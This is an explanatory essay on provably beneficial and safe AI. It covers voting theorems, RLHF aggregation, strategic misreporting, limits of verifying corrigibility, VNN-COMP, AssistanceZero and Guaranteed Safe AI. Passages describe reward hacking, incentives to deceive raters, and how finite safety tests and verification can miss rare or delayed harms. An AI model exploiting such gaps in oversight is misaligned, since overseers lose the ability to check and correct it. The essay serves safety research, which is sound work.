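The robot cooks curry if it uses one scale and pasta if it uses the other. Both scales treat Anna and Ben alike, and no observation of either person could show which scale is right.

Some economists have concluded that one person's gain cannot be meaningfully compared with another's loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Kenneth Arrow held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", while Amartya Sen thought that a planner who wants to know which outcome is best may need such comparisons. According to *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism* (Greaves, 2016), Sen and John Weymark accepted that Harsanyi's theorem may have shown overall good to be a sum of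 the utilities that represent people's choices between lotteries, but denied that this justifies utilitarianism.

Arrow's view is hard to accept completely, since most people are sure that a broken leg is worse for Ben than a stubbed toe is for Anna. But a theorem about total benefit needs more precise comparisons than that, and it would have to assume a scale for comparing benefits between people.

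### What Arrow's theorem rules out

A machine could avoid the comparison by using only people's rankings. A third flatmate, Cara, moves in, and the robot asks all three to rank the dinners.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Curry | Pasta | Fish |
| Ben | Pasta | Fish | Curry |
| Cara | Fish | Curry | Pasta |

Two of the three prefer curry to pasta, two prefer pasta to fish, and two prefer fish to curry. If the robot changes its plan whenever a majority would prefer another dinner, it never starts cooking.

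Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem is not limited to majority voting. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) explain his conditions in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. A rule for combining individual rankings must work for any set of them, produce a complete collective ranking without cycles, and respect unanimous preferences. The collective ranking of curry and pasta must also depend only on how people rank those two, not on what they think of fish. With three or more options, only dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail, meet these conditions.

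Practical voting rules usually give up the condition that the group's ranking of two options should depend only on how voters rank those two, and different rules can pick different winners from the same votes. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters. Four rank the options ABC, from best to worst, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. B wins if the most first choices decide. A wins if C, which has the fewest first choices, is eliminated and its votes pass to those voters' second choices. C wins under the Borda count, which gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second.

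| Rule | How it works | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second | C |
| Instant runoff | Drop the option with the fewest first places, then recount | A |
| Ranked pairs | Ignore the narrowest majority in the cycle | B |

The difficulty would disappear if utilities could be compared between people. Suppose curry, pasta and fish are worth 10, 6 and 0 to Anna; 0, 10 and 2 to Ben; and 1, 0 and 10 to Cara. The rankings are the same as before, but the totals are 11, 16 and 12, so the robot cooks pasta. Adding utilities satisfies Arrow's other requirements. It avoids his theorem because it uses the strength of each person's preferences, which rankings leave out, so it needs a common scale for measuring that strength.

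A machine given only people's rankings could also choose at random. Halpern and colleagues describe maximal lotteries, which are random choices that no other choice, random or not, beats by majority preference on average. For the three flatmates, the maximal lottery gives each dinner a one-in-three chance.

### What chatbot training already does

Developers who train a chatbot on people's comparisons of its responses are combining those people's preferences, often without deliberately choosing a rule. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a fully flexible reward model, the usual method of reinforcement learning from human feedback ranks responses by a version of the Borda count.

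That makes the result sensitive to near-copies. If three people prefer response A to response B and two prefer B, A wins by 3 points to 2. Adding a paraphrase of B that everyone ranks just below the original gives A 6 points and B 7, so B wins.

The comparisons also don't determine which response has the higher total benefit. In one population, everyone prefers A by 0.07. In another, 70% prefer A by 1 and 30% prefer B by 4. Under the noisy-choice model with rationality 1, A wins about 52% of comparisons in both. Choosing A over B gives an average benefit of 0.07 in the first population and −0.5 in the second.

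More reliable people can make this worse, because their mistakes are part of what reveals how strongly they feel. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof for the case where each person makes one comparison and utilities lie between 0 and 1. It shows that if the rationality parameter is large, every rule has a bad case in which the best achievable average utility is about half that parameter times what the machine delivers. At a rationality of 20, that is roughly ten times as much. Halpern and colleagues also report that two comparisons per person are a partial remedy, because under some conditions they are enough to identify the mix of preferences in the population.

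Real reward models must score every response with the same limited set of parameters, so a model that fits well overall can still get individual pairs wrong. A trained model that is linear in fixed features can score one response higher when everyone prefers the other, which violates even Harsanyi's requirement of respecting unanimity.

### When a machine's choices affect who exists

Even if a machine can compare people perfectly, another difficulty remains for decisions that affect which people live, such as how a health service divides its money. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2018) argues that Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI, but that impossibility theorems in population ethics do. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved several of them, and the numbers below illustrate the simplest one that Eckersley describes.

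| World | Population and welfare | Comparison with the world above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 people at 100 | |
| 2 | The same 1,000 at 101, and a million more at 1 | No worse, since existing people gain and the added lives are worth living |
| 3 | 1,001,000 people at 2 | At least as good, since it is equal and the average is higher |
| 4 | 1,001,000 people at 3 | Better, since everyone has more |

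World 4 is therefore better than World 1. But many people also judge that a small, flourishing population is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living, which makes World 1 at least as good as World 4. No utility function can satisfy all four judgements.

Eckersley concludes that machines making high-stakes decisions should stay uncertain about their objectives, and he calculates how uncertain they must be. If the machine may leave some comparisons undecided, it must leave at least two of these four undecided, because any three would determine the fourth. The machine may instead give probabilities. Any consistent ranking violates at least one of the four judgements, so their chances of violation add up to at least 100%, and at least one judgement must have a 25% or higher chance of being violated. For a cycle of n + 1 judgements, the bound is 1/(n + 1).

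The theorem doesn't force this conclusion, since a designer could reject one of the judgements. Some philosophers accept that a huge population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller, happier one. Eckersley thinks it is irresponsible to build such a choice into a machine while people disagree so much about it. But an uncertain machine still has to decide what to do. If it puts numbers on the rival rankings and maximises a fixed average, it has a single objective again, and that objective violates at least one of the judgements. Eckersley suggests that the machine could ask for human supervision, do nothing or look for a clearly better option, though he admits that none of these is ideal.

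### People who misreport what they want

If a machine adds up preferences, people have a reason to exaggerate theirs. In an example from Conitzer's group, three people rate a chatbot's response from 0 to 10. Two give it 6, and the third thinks it deserves 3. She can lower the average from 5 to 4, closer to the score she wants, by reporting 0. If the machine used the median, the result would be 6 either way and she would gain nothing by lying. But the median takes little account of how strongly people feel, so it can't replace Harsanyi's sum.

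The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that this conflict is general. Suppose people can have any preferences and a rule picks the outcome without using chance. The rule can guarantee each person a strategy that is best whatever the others do only if it allows no more than two outcomes or lets one person dictate. Fickinger's group apply this result to assistance games. Anna had reason to teach her robot accurately because they shared a payoff, but when a robot serves a group, each member gains by steering it towards their own payoff.

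One proposed solution is for the robot to learn from work that matters to the people doing it. Suppose Anna values three options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and expects one flatmate to vote for the second and the other for the third. If she votes honestly, the robot breaks a three-way tie at random, which gives her an average of 0.33. Voting for her second choice gives her 0.4, so she lies. But if she votes by doing the task once herself, she also gets the value of the option she carries out. An honest vote is then worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and a lie 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so she votes honestly.

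A second paper with the main title *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) calls a mechanism collegial if people get enough of their reward from their own actions. It calculates that, with three people voting on three options, a third of possible preferences give someone a reason to lie when the act of voting doesn't itself affect the voter's reward. The share falls to a ninth when people's own actions count as much toward their reward as the robot's.

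The incentive disappears completely only if people's own actions count for much more. If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to 10, a person who lies loses at least 1 point in their own work and gains at most 10 from the robot's choice. People are therefore honest if their own work counts more than ten times as much as the robot's choice. In another version, each person takes several turns before the robot acts once, and the robot treats their most frequent choice as their vote. To mislead it, a person must choose badly in at least half their turns, so with the same rewards, more than 20 turns each are enough to keep people honest.

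Microsoft's chatbot Tay shows the danger of letting an AI learn from people who face no consequences for what they teach it. In 2016, pranksters on Twitter took less than 24 hours to teach Tay to make racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such remarks have consequences.

The condition suits a machine that does little compared with the people it learns from. A highly capable machine might watch people for a month and then act for decades, with far larger effects than anything they did themselves. People would then lose little by misleading it compared with what they could gain, and Gibbard's theorem would apply again.

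Even when people honestly choose their favourites, their choices may not reveal the best compromise. If Anna values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and Ben values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the second option has the highest total, but neither would choose it. One proposed robot rewards each person only for options they haven't chosen before, which encourages people to reveal their whole ranking. This limits the worst possible loss but doesn't eliminate it.

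### People who believe different things

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Critch analyzes the case where they don't. He requires the machine's behavior to be Pareto optimal, which means that no other behavior would be better for everyone, with each person judging by their own beliefs.

In his example, a robot has to divide a cake between two people, here Anna and Ben. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Anna is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's camera, and Ben is 90% sure that it will look green. They could split the cake, for 20 each, or they could bet, with Anna getting the whole cake if it looks red and Ben getting it if it looks green. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from the bet, so both prefer it.

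Critch proves that a Pareto-optimal machine must behave as if it were settling such bets. The machine multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what it observed. If Anna and Ben start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the products are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so Anna's weight is nine times Ben's. Giving her the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27 and splitting it scores 20, so the machine gives it all to her. If two people always assign the same probabilities, their weights never change, and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's sum.

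This is a reasonable way to run a bet but a poor basis for a theorem of benefit. If such cakes really look red nine times in ten, Anna gets 27 on average and Ben gets 3, when a split would have given him 20. Both would have expected to be better off, but Ben would be much worse off. After ten independent observations that favour Anna this strongly, her weight would be about 3.5 billion times his. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) suggests that making the bets explicit could help people agree on a contract, provided they remain willing to honour it after the bets are settled, which Ben might not be.

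Critch's result assumes that Anna and Ben know each other's beliefs and still disagree. He leaves open how to stop people from misreporting their beliefs to gain influence.

### Malice and envy

Some people want others to suffer. If hurting Anna lowers her welfare by 2 and raises Ben's by 3, a machine that maximises total welfare should hurt her. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell lists the preferences of evil people among the open problems of aggregation, and cites a 1977 article in which Harsanyi proposed leaving sadism, envy, resentment and malice out of the sum.

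In *Human Compatible*, Russell separates a person's own wellbeing from how much they care about someone else's. If Ben's wellbeing is w_B, Anna's is w_A, and c is how much he cares about hers, his utility is

U_B = w_B + c × w_A.

A negative c means that he gains from her losses. Suppose c is −2 for both of them, and a machine can lower each person's wellbeing by 1. Each loses 1 directly and gains 2 from the other's loss, so both prefer that the machine harm them. Leaving malice out of the sum prevents this harm, but it also violates Harsanyi's premise that the machine respects unanimous preferences. The theorem would then apply to corrected preferences, and someone would have to decide how to correct them.

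Russell also mentions positional goods, whose value depends on having more than other people. If Anna and Ben each care only about having the larger bedroom, doubling the size of both does neither any good. Ignoring such preferences would make it easier to prove a benefit, but the proof would leave out something Anna and Ben care about. Behaviour also doesn't clearly show whether a preference is positional, because someone who bids for the larger bedroom may just want the space.

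### Can a public procedure settle it?

Societies make collective decisions through elections, courts and negotiation, even though no formula has resolved these disagreements. Conitzer and colleagues, who include Russell, argue that AI developers should make such decisions deliberately, using findings about voting from social choice theory. They expect the resulting systems to be fairer, less likely to miss something important and more widely accepted.

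Researchers have suggested several ways to handle disagreement among people. A representative group, chosen like a citizens' assembly, could give feedback on behalf of everyone affected. Several people could rank the same responses, and the developers would combine the rankings using a rule they had chosen and published. A model could predict how different people would vote on a response and then simulate the election. Groups that disagree strongly could have separate systems, though those systems might come into conflict.

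This would be better than an aggregation rule that nobody chose, but someone still has to specify the procedure, including who may vote, which options are on the ballot and how to count the votes. In the example with 23 voters, the choice of counting rule decides the winner. People could vote on the rule, but they would need another rule for that vote. Halpern and colleagues similarly point out that constitutional AI, which trains a model on written principles, still requires people to agree on the principles and on what to do when they conflict. Conitzer's group leaves the design of the procedure to further research.

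A theorem could perhaps prove that a machine carries out the result of a stated procedure. People might have good reason to accept such a machine, as they accept a government they voted against. But the theorem wouldn't prove that each of them is better off. If the flatmates vote on the music and Ben loses, he still gets −4.

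## Can a real system be built and checked against such a theorem?

Suppose researchers had settled on a model of humans, a measure of benefit and a rule for handling disagreement. A developer would still have to get the necessary information from people into a machine, train the machine to behave as the theorem assumes, and confirm that it does.

### How much people and machines have to tell each other

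*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) studies the first of these tasks by counting the bits that people and machines must exchange. The model has N agents, some human and some artificial, and M objectives. Each objective gives a score between 0 and 1 to each of D possible states of the world. The agents have different information and may have different priors. They send each other messages and update their beliefs perfectly. They agree when, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε, except with small probability δ.

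For example, Anna wants to leave a pan on the hob while she answers the door. She knows that the pan boils over easily, and her robot knows how hot the hob is. Suppose safety is one objective. If Anna expects a safety score of 0.6 and the robot expects 0.9, they have to keep talking until the gap is small enough.

The model also includes the distance ν between the priors. If Anna gives one of two states a probability of 90% and the robot gives it 60%, they differ by 0.3 on each state, so ν is 0.6.

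Nayebi proves several lower bounds. In the table, Ω means "at least a constant times this, in the worst case".

| Permitted ways of communicating | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| Any | Ω(M N² log(1/ε)) |
| Those that leave the agents' beliefs no further apart than they started | Ω(M N² (ν + log(1/ε))) |
| Those in which each bit shifts the probabilities by a limited factor and the agents first construct a common prior | Ω(M N² (Dν + log(1/ε))) |

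The N² factor appears because every pair of agents has to agree. In *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi gives this factor less weight because AI systems don't need to agree with each other as long as they agree with people. He considers the number of objectives a more fundamental obstacle and concludes that encoding all human values is intractable.

The first bound alone doesn't justify that conclusion. With two agents, an ε of 0.01 and the constant ignored, ten objectives require about 270 bits and a thousand require about 27,000, roughly a page of text. The number of bits becomes impractical only if the number of objectives is astronomical, for example one for every possible state of the world.

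The number of objectives depends on what Anna and the robot have to agree on. Her entire utility function counts as one objective if they only need to agree on the expected value of one plan, but as a million if they need to agree separately on the expected values of a million plans. Often the robot only needs to know which plan is best. Nayebi's model also allows for this, using an objective that scores the best action 1 and every other action 0.

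The third bound is more worrying because D grows so quickly. A kitchen described by 30 yes-or-no facts has about a billion possible states. With ten objectives, two agents and a prior distance of 0.5, the bound is about 21 billion bits, or 2.7 gigabytes. With 100 facts it is about 2.5 × 10³¹ bits, which nobody could send. But this bound covers only agents who build a common prior in one particular way and whose initial information meets certain overlap conditions. The bound for all ways of communicating doesn't include D.

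Nayebi also shows that perfect reasoners can always reach agreement eventually, after a number of messages on the order of

M N² D + M³N⁷ / (ε²δ²).

The messages can be as crude as "high", "medium" or "low". For agents with limited computing power, his method can take time exponential in D. In one example with two such agents, a single objective and very loose tolerances, his formula gives an upper limit on the number of steps that is about 19 trillion digits long. That limit is for one method, so a better method might need far fewer steps.

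### What a worst case leaves open

Each of Nayebi's lower bounds shows that some combination of objectives and priors takes many bits to communicate, but not how many bits an ordinary person's preferences would take. Similarly, no program can compress every file, yet photographs compress very well because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. Human preferences have patterns too. If Anna dislikes burnt toast on Monday, she will almost certainly dislike it on Tuesday, so the robot doesn't have to ask again.

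They do matter for a theorem that promises benefit whatever a person's reward function is, because such a theorem has to cover the worst case. A theorem could instead cover only preferences with a certain structure, but applying it to real people would then require evidence that their preferences have that structure.

Nayebi's last lower bound concerns rare events. If two agents learn about each other's beliefs by sampling, and those beliefs differ only over one very unlikely state, they need about 1/ν samples to notice the difference. That number is exponential in D if ν is as small as e^(−D). Nayebi infers that reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend, is "globally inevitable" when there are many states and limited samples.

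If two priors are a distance ν apart, any objective's average scores under them differ by at most ν/2, so a disagreement too rare to sample also has almost no effect on the average. Such a disagreement still matters if it concerns a catastrophe that people wouldn't accept in exchange for ordinary gains. Nayebi recommends that designers concentrate their tests on safety-critical situations instead of covering everything evenly. This is sensible, but the designers have to know which situations are critical.

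These limits on communication add to the limit on computation described earlier, that no efficient learner can guarantee more than about 63% of the best result in every assistance game.

### Why no procedure can check every program

No regulator can have a tool that correctly determines, for every finished program, whether it is safe. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. The theorem covers every property that depends on what a program computes rather than how it is written, unless all programs have the property or none do.

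No procedure can decide, for every possible robot program, whether the robot is safe. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that the halting problem, deciding for every program whether it eventually stops, is unsolvable. Given any program P, one could build a robot that sits still while it runs P, then pours boiling water on the floor if P finishes. The robot is safe exactly when P never stops, so a perfect safety checker would also solve the halting problem.

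The program for such a robot can be very short. Suppose P searches the even numbers above 2 for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. To check the robot, the tool would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unsolved since 1742.

Nayebi uses the same construction to show that no procedure can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent has any chance of ever violating corrigibility. He extends the result to overseers with extra help, such as a judge who watches AI systems debate each other. Even an overseer who could look up the answer to every halting problem would fail on some agents that could look up the same answers.

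The usual reply is that designers need to check only their own programs, which they can write in a form that makes checking easy. For example, it is easy to prove that a robot with no motors won't pour boiling water on the floor. In many programming languages, the compiler rejects any program that it can't show to be free of certain errors, including some that would have run correctly. A safety checker could likewise label a system safe only when it has a proof, and a regulator could refuse all other systems. Russell's proposed barrier would also require developers to demonstrate safety before they could pass.

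This is a complete answer to Rice's theorem, but it leaves open how to build a highly capable system in a checkable form. Nayebi lists building only checkable agents as one of three options, along with accepting statistical guarantees and relying on layers of incentives, detection and response. He thinks people are unlikely to restrict themselves to checkable agents, though a law could change developers' incentives.

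### Checking a fixed number of steps

The halting argument depends on unlimited time, because the robot might do harm at any point in the future. If a regulator asks only about the next thousand steps, a tool can simulate them. Nayebi claims that over any reasonable fixed horizon a randomised procedure can decide efficiently whether an agent is safe. He adds that a developer could prove the answer to a regulator without revealing anything else, such as the model's parameters or its users' data.

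The claim looks too strong if taken literally. Nayebi defines a safe agent as one whose chance of misbehaving within the horizon is exactly zero. Suppose an agent fills in a huge sudoku grid at random and misbehaves only if the result is a correct solution. This agent is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. Deciding whether a puzzle has a solution is NP-hard for grids of any size, so almost certainly no checker can efficiently decide whether each such agent is safe.

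Random testing can distinguish an agent that never misbehaves from one that misbehaves fairly often. If 10,000 independent runs produce no failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. But an agent that fails once in ten million runs would almost certainly pass this test, and at 100 million uses a day it would fail about ten times daily.

Nayebi suggests repeating short checks throughout a system's life, much as testers now probe chatbots over a few thousand tokens at a time. But if each check ensures that the chance of failure before the next one is at most 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure over 1,000 such periods could still be as high as 63%. A short check can also miss a plan whose harm comes later. A robot that lets its owner's other appliances fall into disrepair might do nothing wrong in any thousand steps and still leave her unable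 to manage without it.

Any simulation also needs a description of the environment. If that description is wrong, the checker may approve a robot that is dangerous in the real kitchen.

### Why training on a reward is not enough

Most theorems about assistance assume that the robot picks the action with the highest expected value for the human. An engineer could program a small robot that calculates this explicitly. The most capable systems, though, are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that a training program adjusts. Engineers choose the reward, but they don't write the rule that the network ends up following.

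Suppose a tiny network has one adjustable number, w, and reaches for the red jar with probability 1/(1 + exp(−w)). In a standard form of reinforcement learning, when the network picks the red jar, the training program adds

reward × (1 − probability of the choice made)

to w. If w starts at 0, the probability is 50%. A reward of 1 raises w to 0.5 and the probability to 62%. A reward of 2 raises w to 1 and the probability to 73%. The reward determines how far the training program moves w. Nothing in this procedure puts a description of the reward into the network or makes the network seek it.

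The same training can therefore produce many different rules. Suppose the reward is for fetching coffee, and in every training kitchen the coffee is in the red jar. A network that looks for coffee and one that looks for red jars earn the same rewards, so the engineers can't tell from the training record which one they have. In Anna's kitchen, where the red jar contains tea, the network that looks for red jars brings tea.

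This leaves a gap in any proof of benefit. Even if the designers could prove that maximising a certain reward would help Anna, they would need separate evidence that the trained network maximises it, including in situations that didn't come up in training. The gap doesn't mean that trained networks usually go wrong. Nor can we assume that a network trained on a badly chosen reward will end up pursuing that reward.

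### What neural-network verification can certify

One way to get that evidence is to analyse the finished network mathematically. Researchers have compared tools for this every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. Each test consists of a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition its outputs should then meet, and a time limit. In a typical test, the network classifies an image of a handwritten digit, and the tool tries to prove that the answer stays the same however the pixels vary within a small range. The tool can respond with a proof, a counterexample or neither.

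A small example shows how the winning approach works. A network receives the tilt of a cup, x, between −1 and 1. It adds max(0, x) and max(0, −x) to get a spill warning, and the tool has to prove that the warning never exceeds 1.5. The tool first calculates that each term lies between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most 2, which is too loose a bound to prove the property. It then considers two cases. If x is at least 0, max(0, −x) is 0 and the sum is at most 1. If x is negative, max(0, x) is 0 and the sum is again at most 1. These cases cover every possible input, so the property is proved.

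Each split can double the number of cases. A network with 300 such units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good tools calculate tighter ranges so that they need few splits, but no known method avoids this exponential growth for every network.

The 300 units are a realistic number. One of the benchmarks uses the ACAS Xu networks, which were designed to advise aircraft on avoiding collisions and have five inputs and 300 hidden units each. At the other extreme, a benchmark uses VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. Tools can sometimes handle this network because the property concerns only tiny changes to one image. The largest language models have thousands of times more parameters, and a user can type almost anything into them.

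The field is growing. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams, 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended ones. A year later, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report eleven teams with 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates ranges on graphics chips and splits cases much as in the cup example. A new format for stating properties lets researchers refer to several networks at once, for instance to ask whether two networks ever disagree. Even so, the organisers describe neural-network verification as an open problem.

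The tests in one benchmark may take at most six hours in total, enough for 100 tests of 3.6 minutes each. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one, and scores nothing if it runs out of time. The organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance. When tools disagree, a tool that claims a violation has to produce a valid counterexample. A mistaken claim of proof can therefore go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample.

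Many of these proofs also describe a slightly different network from the one people run, because the tools reason about exact numbers while computers round every result. Before 2026 the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the stated conditions by a small margin, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. They now require the input to meet its conditions exactly. A counterexample that misses the output condition by no more than 0.0001 still earns points, but it no longer counts against a tool that claims a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results in borderline cases can still depend on the software that runs the network.

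The greater limitation is that the properties to be proved are hard to define formally. A tool might prove that Anna's robot will still recognise the coffee jar in one photograph if the light changes slightly. It can't prove that the robot recognises coffee jars in general unless someone defines, in terms of pixels, which images show one. To prove that the robot benefits Anna, someone would have to state her benefit as a condition on the network's outputs, which are only commands to the robot's motors.

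### An assistant trained on an assistance game

The most ambitious attempt to build a machine on Russell's plan is an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which Russell co-wrote, describes the system. Only the human player sees the design of the house, but both the human and the assistant can move around an 11 × 10 × 10 grid and place or break blocks. Both gain 1 point for each block that brings the structure closer to the design and lose 1 point for each wrong one.

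Earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, while this one has more than 10⁴⁰⁰. It also has over 20,000 possible actions, though most aren't available at any given moment. With so many possible goals, the assistant can't list each one with its probability, as Anna's drinks robot does, so it has to learn what houses are generally like. It can do some jobs, such as digging out the foundation, with little knowledge of the design, but it needs to know a lot to add the final decorations.

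The researchers first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method that adjusts behaviour directly from rewards. The assistant mostly learned to do nothing. An assistant that doesn't yet know the design usually places blocks wrongly, and the rewards also depend on what the human does, so the benefit of a good guess was hard to pick out from the rewards.

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. A neural network predicts what the human will do next and what reward each move will bring. A search procedure then uses these predictions to try out sequences of moves before choosing a move.

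Laidlaw and colleagues tested each assistant on 1,000 games with a simulated human, using houses that hadn't appeared in training.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the human placed or broke | House built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, basic version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
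| AssistanceZero, search switched off after training | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

With AssistanceZero, the simulated human did 21% less work and completed more of the house. In a study with real players, the players also needed significantly fewer actions when they had the assistant. They rated it much more helpful than an assistant trained mainly by imitation, and nearly as helpful as an expert human. It also learned from corrections. In one game it built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

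This is good evidence that assistance games can be used outside toy problems, but much weaker evidence that the assumptions behind a theorem of benefit hold. The goal, a house design, is complete, fixed and held by one person. The training and test houses come from the same collection, so the assistant's expectations about houses are roughly right from the start. The simulated human is a learned model, and an assistant trained to suit it might do worse with a person who builds differently.

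In the last row of the table, the network did just as well with the search switched off, so it had absorbed the results of the planning. This also matters for verification, because a search for high predicted reward at least has its objective written into the program, whereas nobody has written down or checked the objective of the trained network used without the search.

### Assistance compared with learning from ratings

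Training a chatbot on people's ratings separates learning from acting, whereas an assistance game combines them. According to Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, Rohin Shah and others showed in 2020 that an assistant that learns while acting can satisfy people's preferences better than one that learns a reward first and then acts on it. Like Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Shah's group also reduced the game to planning by a single decision-maker, but they fixed the human's behaviour in advance. AssistanceZero is designed to solve this version.

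The advantage comes from being able to act before learning all of Anna's preferences. A robot that has to learn them before it starts might ask her about every drink in the shop. An assistant can put the kettle on first, since she needs hot water for tea or coffee, and then ask only about the drinks in the cupboard. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) describes the same benefit, which is that the assistant reduces its uncertainty where this affects its decisions.

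Laidlaw and colleagues add that an assistance game removes the incentive to deceive, because the assistant's reward depends on the person's real goal, not on their rating of the result. This is true in Minecraft, where the training program has the design and can count the correct blocks. When a user asks a chatbot for career advice, no program has a record of the user's real goal. Developers could train the chatbot on simulated users with invented goals, but it would then be good at helping those users and not necessarily real ones. If developers went back to measuring the real goal with ratings, the incentive to impress the raters would return. Coding is a promising middle case, where Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that a set of tests the finished program should pass could represent the user's goal.

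No theorem shows that AssistanceZero or chatbots trained on human ratings make their users better off. The evidence that AssistanceZero helps is experimental and concerns averages over one kind of task. A verification tool could add proofs about a network's behavior on particular inputs, but not about a user's welfare.

The learning algorithms by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues have a guarantee, but achieving it would take too long in a game of this size. If each player has 20,000 actions and the constant in the bound is 1, the version without an agreed code guarantees nothing until about 3 × 10⁴² rounds. The running time also grows with the number of possible preferences, and no computer could process 10⁴⁰⁰ of them.

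## Would a proof of safety be easier, and would it hold in the real world?

A proof of safety only has to cover the harms that someone has written down, not everything a person cares about, as a proof of benefit would. It might show, for example, that a machine never exceeds a certain dose or speed, without anyone needing to know the full preferences of the patient or passenger.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-authored, sets out the best-known plan for this narrower aim. It calls a system guaranteed safe if the system comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier uses the world model to check whether the system, or each action it proposes, meets the specification.

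The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the guarantee comes from checking its outputs. This avoids much of the difficulty of verifying a large network directly.

### A drug pump with a proven limit

Suppose a hospital pump gives a patient one dose of a painkiller every hour, and a neural network chooses the dose. The specification is that the patient's body never contains more than 10 mg of the drug. The world model is that the body removes between 20% and 40% of the drug each hour.

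The verifier keeps a running figure, m, for the most that could be in the body, starting from 0. When the network proposes a dose d, the verifier allows it only if

0.8m + d ≤ 10,

and then replaces m with 0.8m + d. If the patient had at most m before, at most 0.8m is left an hour later, and at most 0.8m + d after the new dose. So the true amount never exceeds m, and m never exceeds 10. The limit holds for every hour of treatment, whatever the network proposes. A steady 2 mg an hour always passes, because 0.8 × 10 + 2 = 10.

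The guarantee limits the pump to a cautious dose. A patient who removes 40% of the drug an hour levels off at 5 mg on that dose, half of what the doctors consider safe. Blood tests could narrow the range of removal rates in the world model and allow larger doses.

If the patient's kidneys fail and the body removes only 10% of the drug an hour from the start, then on 2 mg an hour the amount in the body passes 10 mg at the seventh dose and climbs towards 20 mg. The proof is still valid, but it assumes that the body removes at least 20% an hour, which is false for this patient.

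Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the system to check for signs that its world model is wrong. After the third dose, a blood test would show about 5.4 mg in this patient, when the model allows at most 4.9. The pump could then switch to a backup controller long before the drug reached the limit. The backup has to suit the job, since a pump can usually stop giving a painkiller, but a car at speed still needs steering.

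### Options for the three components

Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The scales run from 0 to 5 for world models, 0 to 7 for specifications and 0 to 10 for verifiers.

| | Near the bottom | In the middle | At or near the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | No explicit model, only assumptions hidden in the training data | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | A model proved consistent with the laws of physics, or a proof that covers every possible world |
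| Specification | Human judges' intuitions | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties | Everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | An automated search that would cover every input if it ran forever | A proven limit on the chance of failure, ideally with a proof short enough for people to read |

A high score for one component can't make up for a low score for another. The pump has a perfect verifier, but that didn't help the patient with failing kidneys.

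Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers, but they can't do this for an economy or an ecosystem. For those, Dalrymple's group suggests that language models could write world models as readable programs for experts to audit, or that machine learning could infer a range of plausible world models from data.

People are especially hard to model because an accurate model of a person may be too complicated for anyone to understand. One solution is to list everything the person might do and require the specification to hold in every case. But if the list for the pump includes a nurse injecting 10 mg by hand, the verifier can't approve any dose.

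The top of the specification scale is close to what a theorem of benefit needs. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using the assistance game to write specifications, such as one requiring the machine to be provably beneficial to the human. They accept that this would bring back the problems of learning preferences from behaviour.

### Why "harm to people" is hard to specify

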